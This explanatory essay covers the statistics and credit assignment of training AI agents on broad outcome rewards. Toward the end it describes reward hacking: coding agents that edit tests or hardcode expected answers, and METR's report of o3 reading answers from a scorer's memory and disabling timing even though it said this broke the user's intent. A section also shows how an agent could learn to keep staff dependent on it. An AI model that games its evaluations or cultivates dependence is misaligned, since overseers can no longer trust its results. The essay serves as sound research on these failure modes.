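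*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to collect its own data as it learns. Its algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to C × H³ / gap², again leaving out some terms. The gap is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one, and C now measures how hard it is to cover everything that any of the possible policies might do. For 100 steps, H³ is a million. But comparable algorithms that see a reward at every step also need more data as tasks get longer, and the bound for end scores is only about H times theirs, or 100 times in this case.

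They also construct problems in which end scores are far worse than rewards at each step. These problems have only two steps, so their length doesn't explain the difference. The reward depends on d features of the situation and action. With a reward at each step, the agent needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with d². With only the total, the number grows exponentially with d. Doubling d would roughly quadruple the number of attempts in the first case and square it in the second.

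The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern problems that are manageable for different reasons. The positive results rely on coverage, meaning that the recorded attempts already include the relevant steps or a modest amount of exploration can reach them. The two-step problems have far too much to cover, and an agent with step-by-step rewards succeeds only by exploiting a simple pattern in those rewards, which is hidden when the rewards are added together. So a trainer with varied records of how agents handle refunds can probably learn a lot from final scores, but an agent that has to discover an unusual strategy may need feedback on individual steps.

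Neither paper removes the problem of outside noise. Jia and colleagues assume that the total is exact. Chen, Jia and colleagues allow random scores but put them on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap depends on how large an improvement is relative to the whole range. If monthly profit ranges over $24,000, an improvement of $200 is 1/120 of the scale. The data requirement is proportional to one over the gap squared, so a gap of 1/120 multiplies it by 14,400.

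### When the result arrives late

Delay alone can make learning only slightly harder. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) examines how delay affects regret, the reward a learner loses by not having made the best choice from the start. It finds that delay adds to regret when results follow fixed probabilities, but multiplies it when an adversary can choose the results. An owner who rewards the agent for customers kept after a year gets no results in the first year, but after that new results arrive every day. In a stable market, the main effect of the delay is that initial wait. A market with changing products and competitors is somewhere between the two cases, because last year's results may no longer apply.

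*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that language model training is also very sensitive to differences between the policy that produced an attempt and the policy being updated. If a result takes a year to arrive, the owner would have to either leave the agent unchanged for that year or correct for the difference, and the correction can add a lot of variance.

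Delay also gives noise more time to build up. A good reply worth $20 to the shop still adds $20 to the year's total, but twelve months of random variation in sales make that $20 hard to detect. Some learning methods try to avoid this problem by predicting the eventual result at every step and updating each prediction from the next. *RUDDER* (2018) shows that when a reward is delayed, these predictions stay biased for a long time, because new information arrives only at the end and spreads slowly to earlier steps. Methods that wait for the actual total don't have this bias, but their estimates have the full variance of that total.

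### How much information is in a score?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured the difficulty in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. He estimates that pretraining provides about three bits per token for most of its length, while a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. Reasoning tasks at the time took more than 10,000 tokens, so the model received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For long tasks at the limit of what agents could do, Ord guessed that an attempt took a million tokens, which would give the model less than one bit per million tokens.

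The maximum is one bit, which a model gets only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. Ord notes that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that real training may fall short of them with either method. He adds that scoring partial success could provide more than one bit. He also notes that some bits are worth more than others, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a task succeeded, but usually not to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

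*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* develops that last caveat into a reply. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps, which would be very strange if bits per token were what mattered. According to the essay, most of the bits in pretraining are irrelevant to the task, while a pass-or-fail reward is entirely about the task. The essay accepts that the reward provides few bits, and concludes that reinforcement learning works only because pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behavior.

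This is persuasive for a reward like a passed test but much less so for a broad outcome, because the essay assumes that the reward is correctly specified and describes its single bit as all signal. A profit figure is mostly noise. One month's profit gives an owner only about 0.0005 bits of information about which of the two policies the shop is using, and one month's margin gives about 0.025 bits. Recording profit to the nearest cent adds digits but almost no information about the agent.

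Ord's later *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this rests on little data, because the slopes were read from a few points on charts that have no numbers on one axis. It also cites a newer training algorithm that improved more than twice as steeply as a common one. That debate is about the returns to computing power, so it doesn't settle whether the estimate of bits was right.

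Ord also predicted that as labs relied more on reinforcement learning, progress would become narrower, with large gains on the tasks they trained on and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. Agents in 2026 are useful for a much wider range of work than those of 2025, but the prediction could still be right if labs broadened them by training on more kinds of task. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suggests that recent progress owes more to wider and better training data than to models learning more from each example, and Epoch AI notes that labs have put much of their effort into applying reinforcement learning to new fields. A fair test would compare a lab's progress on tasks it trained on with its progress on other tasks, but outsiders rarely know which tasks a lab trained on.

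### How selection rewards luck

Noise cancels out when training averages over good and bad luck, but trainers often also select for high scores. They might keep the best of several training runs, or teach a model to imitate its highest-scoring attempts.

Suppose the owner has 1,000 candidate policies whose true effects on monthly profit have a standard deviation of $200, and tries each in one shop for one month. If effects and noise both follow a bell curve, the policy with the highest profit will appear to beat the average policy by about $13,000. Its expected true advantage is only about $32, so nearly all of its apparent lead is luck.

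Some kinds of error can stop selection from finding better policies at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a score as true value plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare (as they are with a bell curve), selecting higher scores keeps finding better policies, as long as there is no limit to how good a policy can be. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its extremes are sufficiently more common than extremes of true value, the selected policies end up no better than average as the required score rises. In the shop example, suppose one month in a thousand brings a freak bulk order worth $50,000. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 shops gets such an order, and its policy will probably score highest regardless of how good it is.

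They also prove that a penalty for moving far from the original model doesn't guarantee protection. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can score extremely well by making a few very overrated actions slightly more common, which hardly changes the policy overall. This can happen only if the agent is able to cause the errors and training finds the actions that cause them. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but those were language models that score text. The spending data in Lewis and Rao's experiments suggest that sales are much more prone to extremes. An owner could cap the reward for any one month, but the agent would then get less credit for some large successes that it really did earn.

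An agent can also learn to take bad risks. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied agents that learn by copying the actions that preceded a desired score. In one simple example, a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average overall. Among the attempts that earned 1, a third had gambled. An agent that copies those attempts will gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, because it never sees the gambles that failed. Ordinary policy-gradient training includes the failures, so it doesn't have this problem.

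Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can bring a similar mistake back. Suppose skipping a fraud check saves the shop $100 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $20,000 in the other, for an average loss of $101. Suppose also that four attempts in a group of eight skip the check and four make it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so each skip scores +1 and each check scores −1. About one group in 25 includes a loss. In that group, the unlucky attempt scores about −2.6 and the other three skips score about +0.4 each. The unlucky attempt would score about the same if it had lost $2 million. The four skips' scores therefore add up to +4 in the usual group and about −1.5 in the occasional bad one, so the agent learns to skip the check. Without the division, the rare losses would count in full and the agent would learn to make the check.

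## Can an agent's own contribution be separated from a broad outcome?

Most of the variation in the hypothetical shop's monthly profit comes from causes other than its agent. If the owner could subtract that part, the agent could learn from profit without five centuries of data. In the early 2000s, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino studied a similar problem in teams of robots and software agents that share one goal. A team's result depends on all its members, just as the shop's profit depends on the weather and rival shops as well as the agent.

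### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, describe an agent's reward by two properties. *Factoredness*, which generalizes an earlier definition by Wolpert and Tumer, is the share of possible changes in the agent's behavior that move its reward and the group's result in the same direction. *Learnability* is how strongly the reward depends on the agent compared with everyone else, averaged over many possible changes:

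learnability = (change in reward when only this agent changes) / (change in reward when only the others change)

Low factoredness is a kind of distortion, and low learnability is a kind of noise. But factoredness is cruder than the cosine in the economists' model, because it measures how often the reward favors the better choice and ignores how much each choice matters. A reward could favor the better option in 95 small choices out of 100 and the worse option in the five that decide the result.

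Let G be the group's result and z everything that affects it. The part of z that depends on agent i is zᵢ, and the rest is z₋ᵢ. Agogino and Tumer compare three rewards:

- team reward: G(z)
- individual reward: G(zᵢ)
- difference reward: G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

The team reward gives every agent the whole group's result, and the individual reward gives each agent what it would have achieved alone. The *difference reward* is the group's result minus G(z₋ᵢ), the result without the agent. G(z₋ᵢ) is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the agent had been absent or acted differently. As long as the agent can't affect G(z₋ᵢ), any change in its behavior raises or lowers both its difference reward and the group's result by the same amount, so factoredness is perfect. Learnability is usually better than with the team reward because the subtraction removes some of the other agents' effects.

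Suppose two rovers photograph the same rock and only the best photo counts. Rover A's photo is worth 2 and rover B's is worth 1, so the team earns 2. The individual rewards are 2 and 1. The difference rewards are 1 and 0, because the team would earn 1 without A and still earn 2 without B.

The table gives B's reward in this situation and in two others. In one, B drives to a rock that no other rover is photographing, where its photo is worth 0.5. In the other, B stays put and A's photo comes out slightly worse.

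| Rover B's reward | Both at the same rock | B moves to the other rock | B stays, A's photo drops to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Individual | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

B's move helps the team, but the individual reward penalizes it. The team reward credits B for the move but also penalizes B for A's bad photo. The difference reward avoids both mistakes.

The difference rewards add up to 1, although the team earned 2, so they don't divide up the result. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, does divide it, by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. A would get 1.5 and B would get 0.5. But a fair division of the credit can be a poor training reward. Although the team would benefit if B moved to the other rock, B's Shapley value would still be 0.5, so B would gain nothing by moving.

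### Thirty rovers

Agogino and Tumer tested these rewards on 30 simulated rovers. The team earned more for each point of interest the closer a rover got to it, and only the closest rover counted. A small neural network steered each rover, using sensors that detected nearby points and other rovers. An episode lasted 15 moves, each with some random error.

On a fixed map, 15 points worth 3 each lay on one side and a single point worth 10 lay on the other. Rovers with the individual reward learned quickly but reached only mediocre results. Their reward discouraged them from crossing to the other side even when the team needed them there. Rovers with the team reward learned slowly but eventually did better than those with the individual reward. The difference reward worked very well.

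The harder test had 100 equally valuable points in new random places every episode. The difference reward did best, the team reward did poorly, and rovers with the individual reward got worse as they trained. The individual reward gives a clearer signal than the team reward but often favors the wrong actions, which can evidently do more damage than noise in a reward that favors the right ones.

Calculating the exact difference reward requires knowing where every rover is. Agogino and Tumer also tried an approximation that used only the rovers within one move's distance, which covers less than 3% of the area. It beat the exact version on the fixed map and performed well on the changing one. The approximation had slightly lower factoredness, but rovers could learn from it more easily near the points that mattered. This is encouraging for cases where the counterfactual can only be estimated,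 although the experiment had an exact formula for the team's result and no seasons or competitors to affect it.

Difference rewards also worked outside robotics. Agogino and Tumer report that an earlier system that used them to route data across a network outperformed the standard shortest-path method by a factor of three.

Factoredness and learnability, measured while the rovers moved at random, predicted which rewards would work. Measuring them was 10 to 100 times faster than training the rovers. A trainer with a simulated shop could screen rewards the same way. But a trained agent may reach situations that random behavior almost never produces, and the reward may have low factoredness there.

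A real shop has no formula for its profit without the agent, so the owner has to estimate it. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek, 2020) handles an unknown reward function by training a separate network to predict the reward, then calculating difference rewards from its predictions. In a simulator, the trainer can run the same month twice, with the same customers and the same random events, and leave the agent out the second time. Switching the agent off in randomly chosen real shops gives a fair estimate of its average contribution, but it doesn't show how a particular shop's month would have gone without the agent, so most of the noise remains.

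Errors in the estimate may do less harm than one would expect, because subtracting the counterfactual just changes the baseline in the training formula. If the owner's estimates are $2,000 too high in some months and too low in others, the errors average out like other outside noise, as long as the agent's choices don't affect the estimate.

### Subtracting what the agent can't affect

It may be enough for the owner to predict how good a month the shop was going to have, instead of imagining the shop without its agent. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward the faster it gets to the office. Other drivers cause most of the variation in its travel time, but the car's choice of route also affects it.

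Dietterich and colleagues divide the situation into an outside part, x, and a controllable part, e. Traffic today may affect traffic tomorrow, but nothing the agent does affects x. They also assume that the reward is a sum of two terms, one that depends only on x and one that can depend on x, e and the agent's action. They prove that the value of the best policy then splits in the same way:

V(e, x) = V_outside(x) + V_controllable(e, x)

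The outside term is the same for every policy, so the policy that is best for the controllable part is also best overall. Removing the outside term doesn't stop the agent from responding to outside conditions. If the agent recommends umbrellas on a wet day, the extra sales count towards the controllable part, because they depend on its action as well as on the rain.

The data needed is proportional to the variance, so the reduction can be large. If the shop owner could use outside demand to predict 90% of the variance in profit, the 6,280 shop-months per policy in the earlier calculation would fall to about 628. The 224 similar shops could then finish the test in under six months.

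Margin on handled orders needs only 112 shop-months, and the owner would have to predict about 98% of the variance in profit to match that. But removing the outside part of profit makes it less noisy without making it narrower, so it still includes the quarter of the improvement that margin leaves out.

Removing the outside part doesn't always reduce noise. It helps only if:

Var(outside) > −2 × Cov(outside, controllable)

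The condition fails when the two parts tend to cancel out. Suppose busy months bring in more website sales but also more refunds on the orders the agent handles. If the outside part has a standard deviation of $1,000, the controllable part has one of $2,000, and their correlation is −0.8, their sum has a standard deviation of only about $1,340. Subtracting the website sales leaves the full $2,000, so the agent would need more than twice as much data. The owner can avoid this by subtracting everything that can be predicted from how busy the month is, including the extra refunds. Subtracting an amount that depends only on outside conditions doesn't change the ranking of policies.

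Dietterich and colleagues also wrote two algorithms that find the outside part automatically. The algorithms search past records for combinations of measurements whose next values the agent's actions don't help to predict. They then predict the reward from those measurements, subtract that prediction from the actual reward, and train the agent on the remainder. In a simulation based on five days of data from a mobile phone network, agents trained this way reached their final performance in 165 steps. Agents trained the ordinary way had made 73% of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

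In a test designed to break the covariance condition, removing the known outside part slowed learning, as the theory predicted. The automatic methods learned as fast as ordinary training because they found another outside influence that Dietterich and colleagues hadn't noticed. The problems were small, with at most 30 measurements. A shop's customers and competitors would be much harder to separate into two parts.

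Subtracting demand also makes it easier for the agent to learn that misleading customers raises this month's profit.

### When the agent changes the comparison

The method depends on knowing what the agent can't affect. Suppose the owner predicts each month's profit from the number of website visits and rewards the agent for beating the prediction. A pushy sales policy adds $100 to the margin on handled orders but drives away returning customers worth $300, so profit falls by $200. The drop in visits also lowers the prediction by $300. The agent therefore beats the prediction by $100 more than before, and training strengthens a policy that loses the shop money.

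Holidays, the weather and visits recorded before the agent started would be safer predictors. Automatic methods still require this kind of judgement. Dietterich and colleagues treated measurements as outside the agent's influence if their estimated dependence on its actions and the controllable part of the environment was below a small threshold. A weak influence can fall below that threshold and still matter over thousands of customers. An influence that no agent has yet tried to use also won't show up in past records.

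A condition outside an agent's control at small scale can become controllable at large scale. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) assumes that actions influence only the controllable part of the environment, and suggests trading as a good fit. That is reasonable for a trader whose orders are too small to move prices, but not for one who buys a large share of the market. Similarly, one shop's discounts probably won't affect prices across the market, but they might if thousands of competing shops use the same agent.

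Difference rewards have a related weakness, because an agent can increase its measured contribution by making the shop less able to cope without it. Suppose the agent could write the human staff a guide to handling returns. The guide would raise monthly profit by $100, but it would raise the monthly profit the shop could make with the agent switched off by $300, since the staff would know what to do. The agent's difference reward would fall by $200, so training would discourage it from writing the guide.

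The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. It can learn the behavior if the staff happened to stay dependent in some training attempts and the measured contribution was higher as a result. Each episode must also be long enough to include both the agent's choice and its effect on the staff. An agent has little opportunity to learn this from single conversations, but much more from episodes that each cover a year of running the shop.

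The proof that difference rewards are perfectly factored assumes that the agent can't affect the counterfactual. Switching the agent off after a year violates this assumption, because the agent has already influenced the staff who take over. The owner could instead compare the shop with similar shops that never had the agent, or set the counterfactual estimate before the agent starts. Writing the guide would then add $100 to the reward. But the comparison gets noisier as the shops become less similar or the estimate goes out of date.

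### Which turn deserves the credit?

Subtracting outside demand still leaves one number for a month in which the agent may have sent thousands of messages. A language-model agent works in turns, each made up of a response or tool call and whatever comes back. Researchers have developed many methods for assigning credit to individual turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Some methods estimate how much closer each turn brings the agent to success, others compare attempts that pass through the same situation, and others have a language model review the attempt afterwards.

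Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the first approach. Their agents answer difficult questions by searching for documents, opening them and finding passages. Each question has a short, known answer. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and Tao and colleagues measure how probable it considers the correct answer. They convert this probability into a gap, d, which shrinks as the answer becomes more likely:

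d = 0.1 − (average log probability of each token in the correct answer)

The basic credit for a turn is log(d before / d after), so halving the gap always earns about 0.69. An invented attempt shows how this works:

| Turn | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns a list of links | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent opens a useful document | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Agent opens another useful document | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
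| Agent opens a misleading document | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |

The credits add up to 0.69, the log of the ratio of the first gap to the last. Adding pointless searches can't raise this total. But the search that found the links gets no credit, even though the agent couldn't have opened the documents without it. Tao and colleagues therefore give each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This raises the search's credit to about 0.41. However, a useless turn can also earn credit if it comes just before a useful one.

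Training adds the turn credit, weighted at 0.2, to the usual score for a correct final answer. Tao and colleagues tested this on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with eight attempts per question and up to 60 tool calls per attempt. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research in a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after training on final answers alone, and 35.6% with turn credit added. The larger model scored 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6% at the same three stages.

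Training on final answers alone therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement in both models. Turn credit also sped up learning, and the larger model did better after 160 steps with it than after 200 without it. Most of the detailed comparisons rest on single training runs, but turn credit beat training on final answers alone for both models on all four benchmarks, which is hard to attribute to chance.

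More turn credit wasn't always better. When Tao and colleagues gave it too much weight, the smaller model's score fell to 31.1%. When they spread credit over too many later turns, the score fell to 28.9%, lower than with no turn credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that credit for single steps is more precise but noisier to estimate. Its method mixes step credit with the score for the whole attempt, in proportions that depend on the probability the model assigned to its own response.

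Credit for a turn can also come from the environment's replies. In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A reply such as "Nothing happens" lowers a turn's credit, while confirmation that the agent has opened or picked up an object raises it. Several unproductive turns in a row lower it further. This credit multiplies the return from the task, so an agent that earns no task reward can't make up for it by picking things up.

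With a small model, Huo and colleagues' method succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.9% for a method that scored only whole attempts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the improvement was smaller, from 71.4% to 75.9%, and a rival step-level method reached 78.7%. Huo and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from earlier papers, so small differences don't mean much. An environment that reports whether each action worked is also a big advantage, and agents that deal with customers rarely have it because customers rarely say when a reply had no effect.

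### What a transcript can't reveal

A turn can bring an agent closer to the answer when a different turn would have done the same. TRACE, for example, credits a search that finds the key document even if any sensible search would have found it. Zhang's survey describes two methods, C3 and CCPO, that estimate how much difference a turn made, much as difference rewards do for an agent. C3 compares the actual result with an estimate of what would have happened if a default had replaced the turn. That estimate usually comes from a language model rather than from rerunning the attempt, so the credit is only as accurate as the model's guess.

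Zhang proves that a transcript can be too incomplete to show even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose half of the shop's customers are hesitant, the agent offers a discount to exactly those customers, and everyone buys. The record includes the discounts and the sales, but not who was hesitant.

The hesitant customers may have bought only because of the discount, while the others would have bought either way. Giving everyone the discount would then raise the share of customers who buy by 50 percentage points, compared with giving it to no one. Or the hesitant customers may have been ready to buy anyway, while the others would have found a discount suspicious and left. Giving everyone the discount would then lower that share by 50 points. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, and no amount of additional data of the same kind would distinguish them.

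Experiments can separate an agent's own contribution from a broad outcome. The owner could offer discounts at random, or a trainer could return a simulator to the moment before the offer and run it many times with and without the discount. Zhang proves that the average difference in the simulator is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that everything relevant has been restored. Giving a language model the same text again may not restore everything, because the text may leave out the state of a database or a customer's mood.

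Even perfect reruns can make an irrelevant early step look important. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that when a trainer reruns an attempt from an early step, every later step can also turn out differently, so the agent gets another chance at the step that mattered. The paper's solution is to find the latest step at which a different decision would still have rescued the attempt.

Some failures have two causes. Suppose the agent sends a refund to the wrong customer only if it both misreads the order number and skips the confirmation. If the trainer keeps one mistake constant and varies the other, each looks fully responsible. If the trainer instead reruns the other step each time, and the agent rarely repeats its mistake there, neither seems to matter. The Shapley value assigns half the blame to each. For training, though, it is useful to know the full difference each mistake makes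 when the other is kept constant, because correcting either one would have prevented the failure.

### Long tasks without a right answer

Zhang reports that researchers have mostly tested credit assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, although software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. TRACE's limit of 60 tool calls is somewhat beyond that range. For much longer tasks, Zhang conjectures that assigning credit to every turn will require a lot of computing power and become unreliable, and suggests assigning it at several levels, such as to a plan, then to its stages, then to individual turns. Zhang found no paper that systematically compared using computing power for better credit assignment with using it for more attempts that each get a single score, so it is unclear which trainers should choose. Of the 42 papers Zhang checked in detail, only 10 reported repeated training runs.

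A more basic problem is that some tasks have no single right answer. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not work for a large code change or an open-ended request, where many different outputs would be acceptable. Zhang considers credit assignment largely unsolved when the final reward is uncertain, subjective or indefinitely delayed, and gives the example of whether a personal assistant's user was satisfied. Turn credit could help the shop's agent with refunds, because the order records supply the correct amount. But a conversation that may decide whether a customer comes back next year has no correct answer to measure progress towards, so the owner would have to rely on a forecast.

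## How do agents exploit narrow outcomes?

A coding agent rewarded for passing tests has few of these problems. The tests finish within minutes, and little besides the agent's code affects the result. But passing tests is only part of what makes software good, and an agent can earn the reward while failing at the rest.

Suppose the shop owner asks a coding agent for a program that calculates refunds, and the tests check it on five past orders. The agent might neglect whatever the tests don't check. Its program could calculate all five refunds correctly, but the code could be hard to read, and it could store customers' card numbers where anyone can find them. The agent might also corrupt the measurement by editing the tests or by writing a program that recognizes the five orders and returns the expected amounts. The test results would then no longer show whether the program can calculate refunds.

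The two failures need different fixes. A security test would catch the exposed card numbers, and locking the test files would stop an agent from editing the tests, but neither fix would address the other failure.

### When a reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how an agent neglects what its reward leaves out. A person values L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward covers only J of them (J < L). True value rises with each of the L attributes, and the reward rises with each of the J it covers. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the agent keeps increasing its reward as far as it can.

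One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the agent only for ad revenue and the quality of engagement. The site starts with 1 unit of each rewarded attribute and 7 of each unrewarded one, and the agent shifts resources evenly from the unrewarded pair to the rewarded pair.

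| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each unrewarded attribute | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the reward also improves the overall outcome, because the site has plenty of diversity and very little revenue. After the best point, each gain in revenue and engagement is worth less than what is lost to get it, but the reward keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase the reward.

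Their main theorem is that true value can eventually fall below any level if two conditions hold. The first is *compactness*, which loosely means that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or leaves the world worse than a given level. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. With a minimum of zero for attributes, the website's true value stops falling at 14.1.

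In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm if the minimums are fairly high. In one of his examples, an agent rewarded for only one of two valued features ends with a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each feature but a small gain for someone who started with 2. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though rewards can fail in those cases too.

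Neth proposes a replacement condition. Some feature omitted from the reward must be above its minimum today, and any possible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than today's. If so, pursuing the reward to the end leaves the person worse off. Security probably meets this condition for the refund program, since no gain in speed would make up for letting anyone steal from the shop. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run. They don't show how soon the decline begins, so a trainer who stops early might get the gains and avoid the losses.

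### What the remedies require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent does no harm if it keeps constant every attribute that its reward omits. Any increase in the reward is then an equal increase in true value. But the agent would have to keep many attributes constant that nobody has specified.

They also consider a person who changes the reward as the agent works. In the worst case, the agent destroys a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, so the person should switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up omitted attributes only when this increases the reward. The person should then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the value gained per unit of resources. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement have seven times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so the designers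 should reward revenue and engagement. By the "later" stage the figures have reversed, and the designers should reward diversity and well-being instead. This method guarantees improvement until the sensitivities become equal, provided that the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the reward and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

The two remedies work even better together. If the person always rewards the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent keeps the others constant, the process reaches the best possible state. The proof assumes compactness, no increasing returns in value, and costs that rise at least proportionally.

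Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and a trainer who could do that wouldn't need a partial reward. Neth instead suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall, then trying to construct a better reward. This can't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, but it requires much less knowledge. A trainer could approximate it by having people review a sample of the agent's programs during training.

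### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the economists' multitask model over to AI agents. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. The evaluation covers only K of them. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

- evaluated: λr + (1 − λ)w
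- not evaluated: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the trainer values the quality, and r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it. λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behavior relative to the trainer's goals, which the agent has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang prove that the agent always puts too little effort into unevaluated qualities, and they conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix.

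The effect can still be small. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one, with r = w. An equal split of effort is ideal. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality and loses only 5% of the achievable value. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on that quality and loses 23%.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the trainer has to check how tools work together as well as how each works alone. An agent might search the order records correctly and issue refunds correctly, but pass the wrong order number from one tool to the other. With T tools, they put the number of qualities at no less than:

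N = T + α × T(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools produce 10 + 45 = 55 qualities, and 20 tools produce 20 + 190 = 210. A trainer who can afford two checks per tool covers 20 of the 55, or 36%, and then 40 of the 210, or 19%.

This depends on α staying the same as the number of tools grows. Each new tool may interact with only a few others, as a refund tool does with order records and payments. The last two columns of the table assume that each tool interacts with four others.

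| Tools | Qualities if all pairs interact | Covered by two checks per tool | Qualities if each tool interacts with four others | Covered by two checks per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 36% | 30 | 67% |
| 20 | 210 | 19% | 60 | 67% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4% | 300 | 67% |

Wang and Huang also claim that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow from their model. An evaluation that covered nothing would cause no distortion, because every quality would keep the same relative weight. If the square-root example is extended so that all pairs interact, the share of achievable value lost with λ = 0.5 is 5.7% with 10 tools, 5.0% with 20 and 1.7% with 100. With λ = 0.9, the loss rises from 30% with 10 tools to 39% with 20, and is still about 39% with 100. So more tools can make the problem considerably worse, but mainly for an agent whose behavior depends heavily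 on its reward.

### What if the reward is total value?

The argument assumes that the evaluation covers some qualities and gives the others no weight. Wang and Huang discuss the objection that one overall score could cover everything. They reply that a single number is only one dimension of feedback, so it leaves nearly all of the agent's work uncontrolled.

This is true of an overall score that ignores some qualities, but not of one that equals total value. If the score equals total value, r = w for every quality, so the weight λr + (1 − λ)w is just w, and the agent divides its effort exactly as the trainer would want. In the two-quality example, it splits its effort equally, although it receives only one number. A single number doesn't show which quality improved, which makes credit assignment harder and learning slower, but it doesn't lead the agent to the wrong mix of work.

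Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply to total value either, because it requires the reward to omit an attribute. Both results are therefore arguments against omitting things from the reward, and they support broader rewards in principle. But a trainer would still have to find a measure that includes everything and prevent the agent from manipulating it.

### How often do coding agents cheat?

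Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of capability will neglect what an evaluation omits and also work to weaken the evaluation itself. The conjecture is about work that is hard to assess, but coding agents already tamper directly with their tests.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often OpenAI's o3 model cheated on software and AI research tasks. METR looked for suspiciously high scores, had another model flag suspicious attempts, and checked the flagged ones by hand. It found cheating in 0.7% of attempts on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another set, RE-Bench. One likely reason is that the agent could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

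In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, its program found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and disabled part of the timing, so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. The model earned no reward for its scores on these tests. METR takes the behavior as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward.

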